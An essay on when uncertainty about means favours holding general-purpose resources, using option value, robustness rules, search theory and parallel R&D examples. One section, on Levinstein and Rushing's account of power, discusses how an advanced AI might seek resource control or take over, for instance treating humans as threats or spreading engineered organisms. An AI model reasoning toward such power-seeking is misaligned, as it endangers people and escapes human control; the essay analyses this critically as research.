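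The greenhouse gas in this model stays in the air, but this limits the planner's later choices only if the news could be so bad that she would want negative emissions. Money spent on power stations and other equipment to cut emissions is also hard to recover. Waiting lets the planner decide later whether to buy the equipment, while cutting emissions keeps a cooler climate possible, so the advice to preserve options does not by itself favour either policy.

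### When the agent can learn only by acting

So far, the agent has not had to do anything to get information. Epstein assumes that information arrives "automatically with the passage of time", as the widget price does. But often nobody can find out how well a means works until someone uses it. If the firm could learn the factory's true value only by running it, waiting would be worth 545 instead of 773. Building now is worth 600, so the firm should build now. This is like the well with no survey, where keeping the cash gave the council no new information to guide its choice.

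Siddiqui considers uncertainty about costs as well as prices. Suppose the widget price will stay at 200 and the factory costs 1,600 now, but next year it will cost either 800 or 2,400, perhaps because the price of steel is about to change. Waiting is then worth 636, slightly more than the 600 from building immediately, because the firm can avoid building at the higher cost.

Now suppose a railway company is considering a tunnel that would be worth 1,500. It will cost 800 if the rock is sound and 2,400 if it is not, with equal probability, and the company can find out only by starting to dig. The average cost is 1,600, so a simple comparison of averages tells the company not to build. But if the first 100 of spending reveals the state of the rock, the company can stop when the rock is bad. Ignoring interest, starting is worth

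$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1500-800) - \tfrac{1}{2}(100) = 300.$$

The possible costs are the same as in Siddiqui's example, but the company would learn nothing about the rock by waiting. Here option value is a reason to start early, since the company keeps the option to stop.

An early attempt can also be worthwhile when the agent can't abandon it, if the agent can use what it learns on something else. Suppose a widget factory costs 2,300 and produces 200 worth of goods in its first year, and only running it will show whether it goes on to produce 300 or 100 a year. One factory on its own is worth $-100$ on average. But if it does well, the firm could build a second factory next year, which would then be worth $3300 - 2300 = 1000$, or 909 in today's money. There is a 50% chance of this, so the option to build the second factory is worth 455, and the whole plan is worth about 355. A firm that waits with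 its money in the bank doesn't learn whether a factory would do well, so it never builds one.

The firm needs another 2,300 next year to take advantage of a good result. If it spends everything it has on the first factory and cannot borrow, it will learn that the design works but be unable to act on that knowledge. Agents that learn by acting may therefore need general-purpose resources, but they have to spend some before the rest can have any option value.

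This reasoning may apply to climate policy too. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2012), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, argue that even climate sceptics should reduce emissions. If people are unsure whether emissions cause warming, cutting emissions and watching the temperature could give them evidence they would not get by carrying on as before.

### Testing a claim of option value

Anyone who claims that holding resources has option value should be able to say what the agent will learn, when, from what source, and which choice that information would change. For example, a charity that treats a parasitic disease might keep half its budget in reserve because a better drug may appear. Its current drug cures 60% of patients, and a university is testing a new one that costs the same.

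The charity will learn from the university's report whether the new drug cures more than 60% of patients. If the report is due in two years, the charity can compare the benefit of switching with the harm to patients who go untreated until then. If it is due in ten years, the harm is much greater, and by then the charity may have received enough new donations to pay for the better drug without a reserve.

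The university is running the trial with its own money, so the charity will get the result whether it saves or spends. If there were no trial, the charity would learn nothing by holding a reserve. It could pay for a trial itself, but that would be a separate plan to buy information, with its own costs, not a reason to leave the money in the bank.

Even a prompt and reliable result may not affect what the charity does. If the new drug has to stay cold and the charity's clinics have no refrigerators, the charity will keep buying the old drug whatever the university finds. The trial then gives it no reason to keep a reserve, unless it would use the reserve to buy refrigerators.

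## What if the agent cannot put probabilities on the means?

The charity could estimate how likely the new drug was to beat the old one, but some agents have no basis for such an estimate. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) wrote that a roulette player knows the odds and that even the weather is only moderately uncertain. But he thought nobody had a scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or the price of copper twenty years ahead.

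Decision theorists have rules for choosing when an agent cannot assign probabilities. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines such rules for long-term policy, where analysts can often list the plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood.

Suppose a farmer finds spots on her tomato plants that no adviser has seen before. The cause is either a new fungus or a new insect, and she has no idea how likely each is. She can afford only one treatment and has to order it tonight. A fungicide has a 0.9 chance of saving the crop if the cause is a fungus and no chance if it is an insect. An insecticide has a 0.9 chance if the cause is an insect and no chance if it is a fungus. Her third option is to hire pickers to strip off the damaged leaves, and this has a 0.4 chance of saving the crop in either case. The pickers are a general-purpose resource relative to these two causes.

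| | State 1: fungus | State 2: insect | Average at even odds | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungicide (A) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Insecticide (B) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Pickers (G) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the chance of a fungus is $p$, the sprays are worth $0.9p$ and $0.9(1-p)$. The larger of these is lowest when the farmer thinks the two causes equally likely, and even then it is 0.45, which is more than the pickers are worth. So a farmer who maximises expected value will buy a spray rather than hire the pickers, whatever she believes about the cause.

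### Two rules that need no probabilities

Under the maximin rule, an agent chooses the option with the best worst case. Each spray is useless in one of the two states, while the pickers give 0.4 in both, so the agent chooses the pickers.

Under the minimax regret rule, the agent chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given state is how far it falls short of the best option in that state. If the cause is a fungus, a farmer who hired pickers has a 0.4 chance when she could have had 0.9, so her regret is 0.5. Her regret is the same if the cause is an insect. A farmer who bought the wrong spray has a regret of 0.9, so this rule also favours the pickers.

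Both rules would favour the pickers even if the pickers had only a 0.01 chance of saving the crop. Their worst case would still be better than the sprays', and their largest regret would be 0.89, compared with 0.9 for the sprays. So a general resource can be the recommended choice and still be almost useless, like the town's cash when there were 100 sites. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a related worry, arguing that when an agent has a range of probabilities in mind, maximin lets the most extreme ones determine the decision.

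Oddly, minimax regret can also change its recommendation when an option the farmer would not have chosen becomes unavailable. Suppose the insecticide sells out. She was not going to buy it, so this should make no difference to her. But the best she can now do against an insect is the pickers' 0.4, so the largest regret from buying fungicide falls from 0.9 to 0.4, while the largest regret from hiring pickers stays at 0.5. Under minimax regret, she should now buy the fungicide. The rule's earlier support for the general resource depended on there being a good specific means for each state, including one she would not have bought. Maximin still favours the pickers.

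### Tossing a coin

The farmer can also toss a coin, and buy fungicide if it lands heads and insecticide if it lands tails. Whether the cause is a fungus or an insect, she has a half chance of buying the right spray and so a 0.45 chance of saving the crop. The coin toss beats the pickers on both rules, because its worst case is 0.45 compared with 0.4 for the pickers, and its largest regret is 0.45 compared with 0.5.

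This argument assumes that she judges the plan before the toss. Once the coin has landed heads, she is about to buy fungicide, and its worst case is 0. If she applies maximin again then, she will ignore the coin and hire the pickers after all.

The statistician Howard Raiffa used the same kind of coin toss in 1961 to criticise people who avoid bets with unknown odds. *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* replies that the timing of the toss is crucial. A toss before the state of the world is settled protects the agent only from the viewpoint she has before the toss, whereas a toss afterwards can protect her in each state. The same problem arises in economic experiments. If a subject bets both on and against an event, and a coin decides which bet counts, she has an even chance of the prize whatever happens. According to *Randomize at your own Risk*, the argument that this is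 a complete hedge relies on the uncertainty being resolved before the toss. The farmer's coin meets this condition, because the pest is already in the field even though she cannot identify it.

Ignoring the coin's odds is also a problem, because the pickers' 0.4 is a matter of luck too. By the end of the season they will either have saved the crop or lost it, and if the farmer counted only final results, all three of her original options would have a worst case of 0. Maximin favours the pickers only because she judges them before their luck is known. She can reasonably treat the coin differently if she might change her mind after seeing it. But if she asked the supplier to toss the coin and send an unmarked drum, she would have no new reason to change the order, and the case for judging the plan as a whole then seems fairly strong to me.

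Letting the farmer toss a coin between the sprays weakens the claim that robustness favours general resources. Maximin and minimax regret favour the pickers over either spray alone. But to beat the coin toss, the pickers need a better than 0.45 chance of saving the crop, and at that level they would also be the best choice if she thought the two causes equally likely. So in this example, having no probabilities gives her no reason to hire pickers that she could not also have had with probabilities.

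General resources do better when there are more candidates. If there were ten possible causes, each with its own spray, a farmer who chose a spray at random would have a 0.09 chance of saving the crop, and pickers with a 0.4 chance would be far better. Here too, a farmer who gave the ten causes equal probabilities would prefer the pickers.

A robust plan may also contain no general resource. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study from 2000 in which Robalino and Lempert compared three climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and both together. They looked for where each policy had low regret across 1,611 plausible combinations of assumptions about the economy and the climate. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences and the new technologies either became cheaper with scale or spread as people learned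 about them. That policy combines two specific means, and none of the three involved holding money back.

### Counting the good outcomes that remain possible

Operational research, the study of how organisations should plan their activities, has a different measure of robustness for decisions made in stages. Gupta and Rosenhead (1968), in *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions*, studied companies that invest over many years. The scheme that looks best today may prove poor before the company has finished it. Rizakou (1995), in *Scenario-Robustness Methodology*, explains the method by distinguishing a decision from a plan. A decision commits resources, and only a further decision can reverse it. A plan is a working hypothesis about later decisions, so the planner should concentrate on getting the first decision right.

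Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, defines the robustness of a first commitment $d_i$ as

$$r_i = \frac{n(S_i)}{n(S)},$$

where $n(S)$ is the number of acceptable options at the end of the planning period and $n(S_i)$ is the number of those that the organisation can still reach after $d_i$.

Suppose a health council can begin by building a hospital ward or by training general nurses. Its planner lists six acceptable health systems that the region could have in ten years. The ward is compatible with two of them and the training with five, so the ward scores 0.33 and the training 0.83. Best, Parston and Rosenhead (1986), in *Robustness in Practice*, describe a planning system of this kind for a regional health council in Ontario. They surveyed experts about the future and grouped the answers into several different futures for the council to plan against, rather than pushing the experts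 towards agreement.

A first step can leave bad outcomes open too. Rizakou's second score, debility, is the share of unsatisfactory outcomes that remain possible. If the planner lists four bad outcomes, and the ward leaves one open while the training leaves three, the ward's debility is 0.25 and the training's is 0.75. Rizakou's combined score is $\alpha$ times robustness minus $(1-\alpha)$ times debility. The ward and the training tie when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and a more cautious council, with a lower $\alpha$, would build the ward. General-purpose resources will often score high on both measures, because an organisation can waste money or staff in as many ways as it can use them well.

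The method does not fully avoid probabilities. As Mogensen and Thorstad note, Rosenhead and two colleagues acknowledged in 1972 that using their score is equivalent to giving every possibility the same probability, if all acceptable outcomes are worth 1 and all others 0. The score therefore depends on how the planner draws up the list. Suppose the training is also compatible with one of the ward's two systems, and the planner now lists each of those two systems in four versions that differ only in the layout of the building. There are now twelve acceptable systems, and the ward and the training are each compatible with eight. Both score 0.67, so the training has lost its lead although nothing about the region has changed.

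### Robustness without learning

Rosenhead's score is close to option value, because keeping outcomes open is usually worthwhile only if the organisation will learn which one to choose. A plan that is robust in the farmer's sense can help even if the agent never learns anything. For example, the pickers have the same chance of saving the crop whether or not anybody discovers what caused the spots.

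A plan can also have high option value but little robustness. Suppose the farmer posts a leaf to a laboratory and keeps her money until it replies. If the reply comes in time, she buys the right spray and has a 0.9 chance of saving the crop. If it comes late, she loses the crop. If she knows the laboratory is on time in four cases out of five, this plan is worth 0.72, far more than hiring the pickers. But if she has no idea how reliable the laboratory is, the plan has a worst case of 0 and a largest regret of 0.9, so she should hire the pickers under both rules.

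People hold money because they expect information, as Kapur's investor does, and also because they don't trust their own forecasts. Keynes was more interested in the second reason. He was puzzled that anyone would store wealth as money, which earns nothing, when almost every other way of storing it earns some interest or profit. He answered that the desire to hold money is "a barometer of the degree of our distrust of our own calculations". Most of the time, he thought, people cope with an unknowable future by assuming that it will resemble the present, trusting current prices and copying one another. When these habits suddenly fail, they want money, even if they aren't waiting for any particular piece of news.

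Keynes called the grounds for this behaviour partly reasonable and partly instinctive, so he was explaining what people do without proving that they should do it. A distrustful investor still needs some reason to think cash will serve her well enough in the futures she fears.

His account also shows why a greater desire for a general-purpose resource may not lead to larger holdings. In a crisis, many people want more cash at the same time, but the amount available hardly increases. Interest rates rise and securities prices fall until some of those people decide that selling is no longer worth it. The greater desire for cash therefore appears in the premium that people demand for parting with money rather than in the total amount of cash.

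### Robust plans and three kinds of power

In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) apply the idea of robustness to the argument that a capable AI system will probably seek power at humanity's expense, because power helps with almost any goal. They think this argument confuses three meanings of "power".

Resource control power is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's work and decisions. The President of the United States has a great deal of it. Control of one of Jupiter's moons would not count, even if it were useful to someone, because it would not decide humanity's fate.

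Goal robust power is being in a position to achieve a fixed goal in many different circumstances. Levinstein and Rushing imagine two people on their way to an airport, one of whom has money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down. The money makes her more powerful because it lets her change her plan. They also point out that near the end of a chess game, with few pieces left, a player can work out a route to checkmate, but in the opening she can't see that far, so she takes control of the centre, which will help her against most of what her opponent might do.

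An agent has goal agnostic power if an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal thinks the agent is likely to achieve it. The observer's uncertainty, like the traveller's uncertainty about the town, matters for forecasting but not for the agent's own choice.

Levinstein and Rushing expect an AI system with a distant goal to seek goal robust power, because it cannot foresee every step. They allow some exceptions, such as an agent that prefers a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success. They also stress that the sources of this power depend on the agent's goal and abilities. Money is not much help to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk, and a car gets its owner to work on time only if she can drive.

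Their two main examples depend a good deal on learning. The traveller sees that the bus has broken down before she pays for a taxi, and the chess player sees her opponent's move before she chooses her own. If the traveller had to pay for one form of transport in advance and could not switch, the taxi money would not have this advantage. So these examples support robustness mostly through option value. Their example of an investor who buys many shares instead of betting on one does not depend on learning.

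They think it is much less clear whether an AI system would also seek control of resources. They consider a great mathematician who wants to spend her life proving theorems. She needs to stay alive and have some money, and she would cross the street for another $10 million, but she might not give up years of mathematics to become rich. Being president is useful for even fewer goals, since it would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press. And a person who wants 100,000 followers on Twitter could become famous, pay people, write cutting tweets or take over the world. An observer can't tell which of these is best without knowing a lot about that person.

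The same doubts apply to an AI system whose goals and starting position nobody yet knows. It might have no body and need people to trade with, or it might find some other plan simpler than a takeover. But it might also see humans as a threat to its survival, need large amounts of a material that they also need, or kill them as a side effect of something else. Levinstein and Rushing conclude that it would be unreasonable to be very confident either way, and they put the probability that an advanced system will pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%.

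Later writers have reached cautious conclusions for other reasons. Tarsney questions how much we can predict from the claim that power is useful for most goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that no leading defence establishes a strong enough version of the claim to support the argument about AI.

Levinstein and Rushing add that an agent can seek goal robust power only if it can distinguish how the world is from how it wants the world to be, and judge how easily a plan could fail. It must also be able to work backwards from its goal to what must be true first, and then break those conditions down further. A traveller who does this will notice, for example, that the bus and the taxi both depend on traffic, while the train depends on the state of the track.

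They think these abilities make an agent less likely to grab resources. An agent that works backwards from its goal will value only the conditions its plan needs, and these may have little to do with wealth or political control. Their example is an AI system that wants to calculate the digits of π. Hardy microbes that calculate π and spread through the galaxy might survive an accident or a hostile civilisation better than a universe full of computers would. On Earth, the system might care less about seizing chip factories than about making sure that some economy can keep producing and improving chips.

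The π example is less reassuring than Levinstein and Rushing suggest. Engineered organisms that survive in every environment could be dangerous to people who live in one of those environments. A system trying to ensure that an economy kept producing chips might have to influence what many people do, which is part of what they mean by resource control. The mathematician turns down wealth because earning it would take years she could spend on theorems, but an AI system that could run many copies of itself might not have to choose between the two.

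## When is it better to investigate, or to back several means at once?

The council with the cash relied on a survey that was coming anyway. An agent that doesn't know which means will work can also spend resources to find out, try several specific means, or use a doubtful means sparingly. Any of these may help it achieve its goal more than a larger reserve would.

### Paying to find out

Suppose nobody has planned a survey, but a surveyor who is never wrong offers to find the water before the council orders its fixed rig, leaving enough time to install it. With four equally likely sites, the rig has a 0.25 chance of producing a well without her and is certain to produce one with her. The council should therefore give up at most a 0.75 chance of a well for the survey. If her fee leaves only enough money for a cheaper rig, the council should still hire her if that rig has a better than one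 in four chance of reaching water at the right site.

In general, her survey is worth $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the most likely site. If the council already had good evidence for the eastern site and $p$ were 0.7, the survey would be worth only 0.3. If the council had already fixed its rig to the ground, the survey would be worth nothing.

The council keeps its money for the few weeks the survey takes, but it needs no extra money except the fee. It buys the same rig and installs it in time, so it avoids the conversion loss that reduced the value of cash to 0.51. A quick and reliable investigation can therefore make a specific means better than a general one.

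If the survey were free, the council could not expect to lose by doing it. This follows from Good's theorem (I. J. Good, 1967), which states that an agent that maximises expected utility can expect to do at least as well by getting free information before it chooses as by choosing without it. The proof is the inequality given earlier for choosing after learning. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

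The theorem doesn't apply if getting the information makes the available actions worse. For example, if the neighbouring towns see the surveyors and hire every rig, the council may be worse off for having looked. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. Wheeler describes the usual Bayesian reply, that such cases involve a hidden cost of learning and so are not exceptions. This saves the theorem, but the council still has to estimate that cost before it can decide whether to look.

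The surveyor might also charge by the site. If she checks the northern site, she has a one in four chance of finding the water there. If she doesn't find it, the council picks one of the other three sites, with a one in three chance of being right. One check therefore raises the council's chance of picking the right site from one in four to one in two.

Suppose each check costs the town as much as losing a 0.3 chance of a well. A single check isn't worth that, since it adds only 0.25. But the council should still start checking if it can continue. It never needs more than three checks, because if all three fail, the water must be at the last site. On average it needs 2.25 checks, which cost 0.675, and it always finds the water. The plan is therefore worth 0.325, while guessing is worth 0.25. An agent that judged each check on its own would not make the first one.

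### Testing one means at a time

Ruling out one of the council's sites makes the others more likely. Often, though, when one means fails, we learn nothing about whether the others will work. Weitzman (1979) worked out the best order of testing for this case in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. He imagined Pandora facing several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a fee for opening it. She opens as many as she likes, one at a time, then keeps the best prize she has found.

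Weitzman gave each box a reservation price, the guaranteed prize that would leave Pandora indifferent between stopping with it and paying to open the box while keeping that prize as a fallback. She should open the closed box with the highest reservation price next, and stop when she holds a prize larger than the reservation price of every closed box. Each reservation price depends only on its own box, so she doesn't have to compare every possible order of opening the boxes.

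Suppose a means is worth 1 with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, and costs $k$ to test. If $z$ is its reservation price, then

$$z = p + (1-p)z - k,$$

which gives $z = 1 - k/p$.

For example, a paint maker needs a red pigment that will not fade, and she has two candidates. A mineral has a 0.25 chance of working and costs 0.05 to test, so its reservation price is 0.8. A plant dye has a 0.1 chance of working and costs 0.01 to test, so its reservation price is 0.9. She should test the dye first. Either order gives her a 0.325 chance of finding a pigment, but her expected cost is 0.055 if she begins with the dye and 0.0575 if she begins with the mineral. When all successes are worth the same, Weitzman's rule amounts to first testing the means with the highest chance of success per unit of cost.

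The rule assumes that she can go on to the other candidate. If she has time for only one test, she should choose the mineral, which is worth $0.25 - 0.05 = 0.2$, compared with 0.09 for the dye. Weitzman acknowledged that his rule can give the wrong order when the searcher may open only some of the boxes, and that a binding deadline favours less risky boxes.

His own example is a firm that will use only one of two new production methods. The alpha method costs 15 to develop and will save the firm 100 or 55, with equal probability. The omega method costs 20, takes twice as long, and will save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the firm should start with omega, because its reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. Starting with omega makes the whole programme worth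 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

The order depends on the chance of a result good enough to end the search. Omega's likely failure doesn't count against trying it early, because the firm can still develop alpha afterwards. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) attributes this order to the searcher learning more about what to do next from the box that looks worse.

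In Weitzman's model, Pandora can keep a prize only if she has opened its box. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, lets her take one box unopened, and shows that this can change the order in which she should open boxes and when she should stop. Suppose the mineral costs only 0.02 to test and the dye's chance of working is only 0.05. The reservation prices are now 0.92 for the mineral and 0.8 for the dye, so Weitzman's rule puts the mineral first. But if the paint maker can sell untested paint, and faded paint is no worse for her than no paint, she should test the dye and use the mineral untested if the dye fails. She needs to test only one of the two, and the dye is cheaper to test.

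### Trying several at once

Testing several means in turn takes time. Suppose an agent has four possible means, each of which takes a year to build and try and has an independent 0.25 chance of working. If the agent has four years, it can try them one after another and stop at the first success. It then has a 0.68 chance of succeeding and pays for about 2.7 attempts on average. If it has only one year, it can get the same 0.68 chance by building all four at once, but it always pays for four. If it instead builds one and keeps the rest of its money, its chance is 0.25, and it learns of a failure too late to build another.

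Nelson (1959) argued in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that the US Air Force should develop competing aircraft designs when it wants a large technical advance, has real doubts about which design is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. In 1961 he illustrated the argument with a fighter aircraft example, which Scherer (2011) recounts and criticises in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

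Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4, it turns out to be a good design, which costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months to complete. Otherwise, completing it costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. The Air Force tests its prototypes and completes one aircraft, choosing a good design if it has one. The last column of the table adds $1 million for every month the Air Force waits.

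| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three in turn | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Development is faster and cheaper with two prototypes than with one. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it reduces the chance of being left with a poor design from 0.6 to 0.36. Completing a poor design costs an extra $50 million, so the second prototype saves $12 million on average. A third saves only another $7.2 million in development costs, which is less than it costs to add, so it is worthwhile only because it also saves time.

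Scherer points out that Nelson left out the plan in the last row. Under this plan, the Air Force builds up to three prototypes, one at a time, and goes on to the next only if the last one is poor. This is the cheapest plan in the table if delay costs nothing. But building three prototypes at once is better than building them in turn if a month's delay costs more than about $0.54 million.

Even the parallel plans in this example leave most of the money uncommitted at first. With three prototypes, the Air Force spends $30 million before the tests and chooses where to spend the other $50 million or $100 million afterwards. Parallel effort is partly a way to investigate, and the uncommitted budget is useful because of what the prototypes reveal. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* lists better information, open options and protection against an unsatisfactory outcome among the benefits.

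An agent can also combine the two approaches by trying several means at once and adding more if they fail. In one of Scherer's calculations, each project has a 0.05 chance of success, and the agent wants a 0.95 chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule runs 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects in successive periods. The larger batches come later because an early success would make them unnecessary.

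Another reason to go slowly is that an agent can learn from one attempt how to improve the next. Testing everything at once gives up this benefit, and *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* models the choice as a trade-off between such learning and speed. Scherer adds that lessons from one project may also help others running at the same time, which makes parallel effort more attractive.

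### The routes to the atomic bomb

The United States pursued several methods in parallel on a very large scale in the Manhattan Project, its programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so it is very hard to separate. Plutonium has to be made in a nuclear reactor.

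In May 1942, a committee reviewed four ways of producing uranium-235 or plutonium for an atomic bomb. It could not identify a clear front-runner and was unwilling to abandon any of them, so it recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible (Gosling 2010, *The Manhattan Project*). Scherer counts five methods, each expected to cost about $100 million. Leslie Groves, the general who took charge that September, told scientists that time mattered more than money and that they should pursue more than one approach if no single design stood out.

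Three of the committee's four routes were ways to enrich uranium, or raise its proportion of uranium-235. The project later added liquid thermal diffusion, which an earlier committee had dismissed in 1940. The enrichment figures below come from the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, and the count of plutonium devices comes from the Department of Energy.

| Route | What it delivered |
|---|---|
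| Centrifuge | Nothing during the war, as the project cancelled it in November 1942 |
| Liquid thermal diffusion | Uranium with up to 0.9% uranium-235 |
| Gaseous diffusion | Uranium with 1.1%, 7% or 23% uranium-235, as more of the plant opened |
| Electromagnetic separation | Uranium with up to 90% uranium-235 |
| Reactors | Plutonium for three devices by the end of August 1945 |

The uranium plants began as competing ways to enrich uranium and became stages in one process. Planners had expected gaseous diffusion to supply most of the uranium-235, but engineers struggled to make a suitable barrier for the gas to pass through. In 1943 the project limited the diffusion plant to supplying partly enriched material for the electromagnetic plant. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* concludes that all three plants were needed to make enough material for the one uranium bomb,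 which the United States dropped on Hiroshima. The calculation with four independent means omits the benefit of combining means, since it counts only the chance that at least one works alone.

The plutonium route was more of a separate alternative. The National Park Service's *Producing Plutonium* records that it supplied the plutonium for the first test and the Nagasaki bomb. In hindsight, the United States could have built a bomb by the summer of 1945 without any of the uranium plants. But nobody could have relied on this in 1942, when the chemical company DuPont told Groves that plutonium might be available in quantity by 1945 at best, and that the chances were low.

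A large reserve would have been a poor substitute for starting early. The main plants took years to build and get working, so money held back until 1944 would have come too late to pay for another like them. The project also skipped the usual pilot plants, so it discovered many faults only when it switched on the full-scale equipment, and waiting would not have revealed them. The first section of the electromagnetic plant broke down so badly that Groves shut it in December 1943.

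Thermal diffusion was an exception, since the project added it late and quickly. In September 1944, Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant with 2,142 separating columns running. He could do this because the Navy had been developing the method independently since 1941 and the power station for the gaseous diffusion plant could supply the steam. General-purpose resources such as money and steam were useful at short notice only because the Navy had already worked on thermal diffusion.

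### Using less of an uncertain means

Some means come in doses. The agent can then respond to uncertainty by choosing how much to use, as well as which one.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 20 points too high, and a doctor has to choose a single dose of a drug. The drug lowers blood pressure by 1 point per milligram on average, but its effect varies between patients, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points per milligram. If she were certain of the average effect, she would give 20 milligrams. She wants to minimise the average squared error, so missing the target by 10 points is four times as bad as missing it by 5, and too low is as bad as too high.

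Let $g$ be the change she wants, $x$ the dose and $b$ the drug's uncertain effect per milligram. The expected loss is

$$E(bx-g)^2 = (x-g)^2 + 0.25x^2.$$

The term $(x-g)^2$ comes from missing the target on average, while $0.25x^2$ comes from the uncertain effect, which matters more at higher doses. The loss is smallest when $2(x-g) + 0.5x = 0$, so $x = g/1.25 = 0.8g$. The best dose is 16 milligrams. It lowers blood pressure by only 16 points on average, but it reduces the average squared error from 100 to 80. If the mean effect is $m$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma$, the best dose is

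$$x = \frac{mg}{m^2+\sigma^2}.$$

This result comes from *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967), a paper on economic policy. A central bank that is unsure how strongly interest rates affect the economy may have a reason to change them less. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) quotes the economist Alan Blinder's advice to work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less". The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* notes that policy-makers may accept a worse average result in return for less variation, as the doctor does when she aims for 16 points instead of 20.

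If a second drug has the same average effect and the same uncertainty, the doctor should usually use both. If the two drugs' effects vary independently, the best plan is about 8.9 milligrams of each, which reduces the average squared error from 80 to 44. When one drug is weaker than expected, the other often is not, so their errors partly cancel. This lets the doctor use a larger total dose with less risk.

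She should use the second drug even if its effect is less predictable than the first's. If its standard deviation were 1 instead of 0.5, the best plan would include 3.3 milligrams of it and 13.3 of the first drug, for an average squared error of 67. Brainard found that policy-makers should in general use all their instruments, even when they have only one target. His result assumes that adding an instrument has no fixed cost. A drug that required a separate clinic visit might not be worth adding for 3.3 milligrams.

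The benefit is smaller when the instruments tend to fail together. If the effects of the two equally good drugs have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both depend on how well the patient's liver works, using both reduces the error only to 63. Even an unlimited number of such drugs could not reduce it below 44. If the effects are perfectly correlated, using both drugs is no better than using one.

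Brainard's result depends on too much being as harmful as too little. Under that assumption, the doctor needs less of her drug when she is unsure of it, which seems to reverse the usual argument about resources. Suppose instead that a fire crew needs at least 20 tonnes of water to reach a fire, and extra water does no harm. The amount that arrives per tonne pumped is normally distributed, with a mean of 1 tonne and a standard deviation of 0.5. (More than a tonne can arrive because the hoses also draw from a stream.) To be 84% sure of having enough, the crew has to pump 40 tonnes, twice what it would need if the pumps were predictable, whereas the same uncertainty makes the doctor use a fifth less of her drug.

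### Choosing a response

Investigating works best when an answer is easy to get, would change the agent's choice, and arrives before the agent has to commit. If the agent can find out only by trying the means, it should usually try them one at a time when it has time, and start several together when the deadline is close or each takes long to build. Using less makes sense if the agent can adjust the amount and might do harm by overshooting. A reserve is better when useful information will arrive without any effort from the agent, and the agent can then quickly turn the reserve into whichever means now looks best.

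These responses compete for the same budget, but money can pay for any of them. Each can therefore be a reason to acquire money, even when spending on it is better than saving the money. The agent with four means and four years expects to pay for only 2.7 attempts, but it needs enough money for four. When copper ran short during the Manhattan Project, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury's reserves to wind the magnets of the electromagnetic plant.

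Investigating first can also reduce the amount of money needed. A council that must be certain of getting water needs a smaller treasury if a perfect survey costs less than the three digs it saves.

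## When does uncertainty about means give no reason to acquire more?

An agent may have good uses for its first million and none for its second. Even free options need not improve its best plan, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, and the agent might not use them well. Resources are also seldom free. Tarsney defends idealised results about acquiring power by comparing them with Good's theorem, which is informative even though information is almost never literally free. That is a fair defence of studying the ideal case, but an agent deciding whether to raise a second million still has to work out what the money would add and what raising it would take.

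### Falling returns

A conservation trust wants to establish one breeding colony of a rare seabird. It has a long list of islands that might suit the birds, and each release has an independent 0.2 chance of founding a colony. The chance of getting a colony with $n$ releases is $1-0.8^n$, which is 0.2 with one release, 0.67 with five and 0.89 with ten. The $n$th release adds only $0.2\times 0.8^{n-1}$, because it makes a difference only if all the others fail.

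Suppose a release costs 0.02 of what a colony is worth to the trust. The eleventh release adds 0.021 to the chance of success and the twelfth adds 0.017, so the trust should raise only enough money for eleven. Eleven is the right number whether it releases the birds all at once or one island at a time, as long as it has to raise the money beforehand and has no use for what is left over. If it goes one island at a time, there is a 91% chance that it would never spend the money for a twelfth release.

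An agent that can easily get resources later has less reason to get them now. The trust, for example, needs much less at the start if its donors will give more after each failure. In that case, each new release costs 0.02 and has a 0.2 chance of producing a colony, so the trust should continue until one succeeds, which takes five releases on average.

Less reliable means call for more attempts up to a point, and then for fewer. If a release still costs 0.02, the trust should fund the following numbers:

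| Chance that each release succeeds | Releases worth funding | Chance of a colony |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 0.60 |
| 0.03 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

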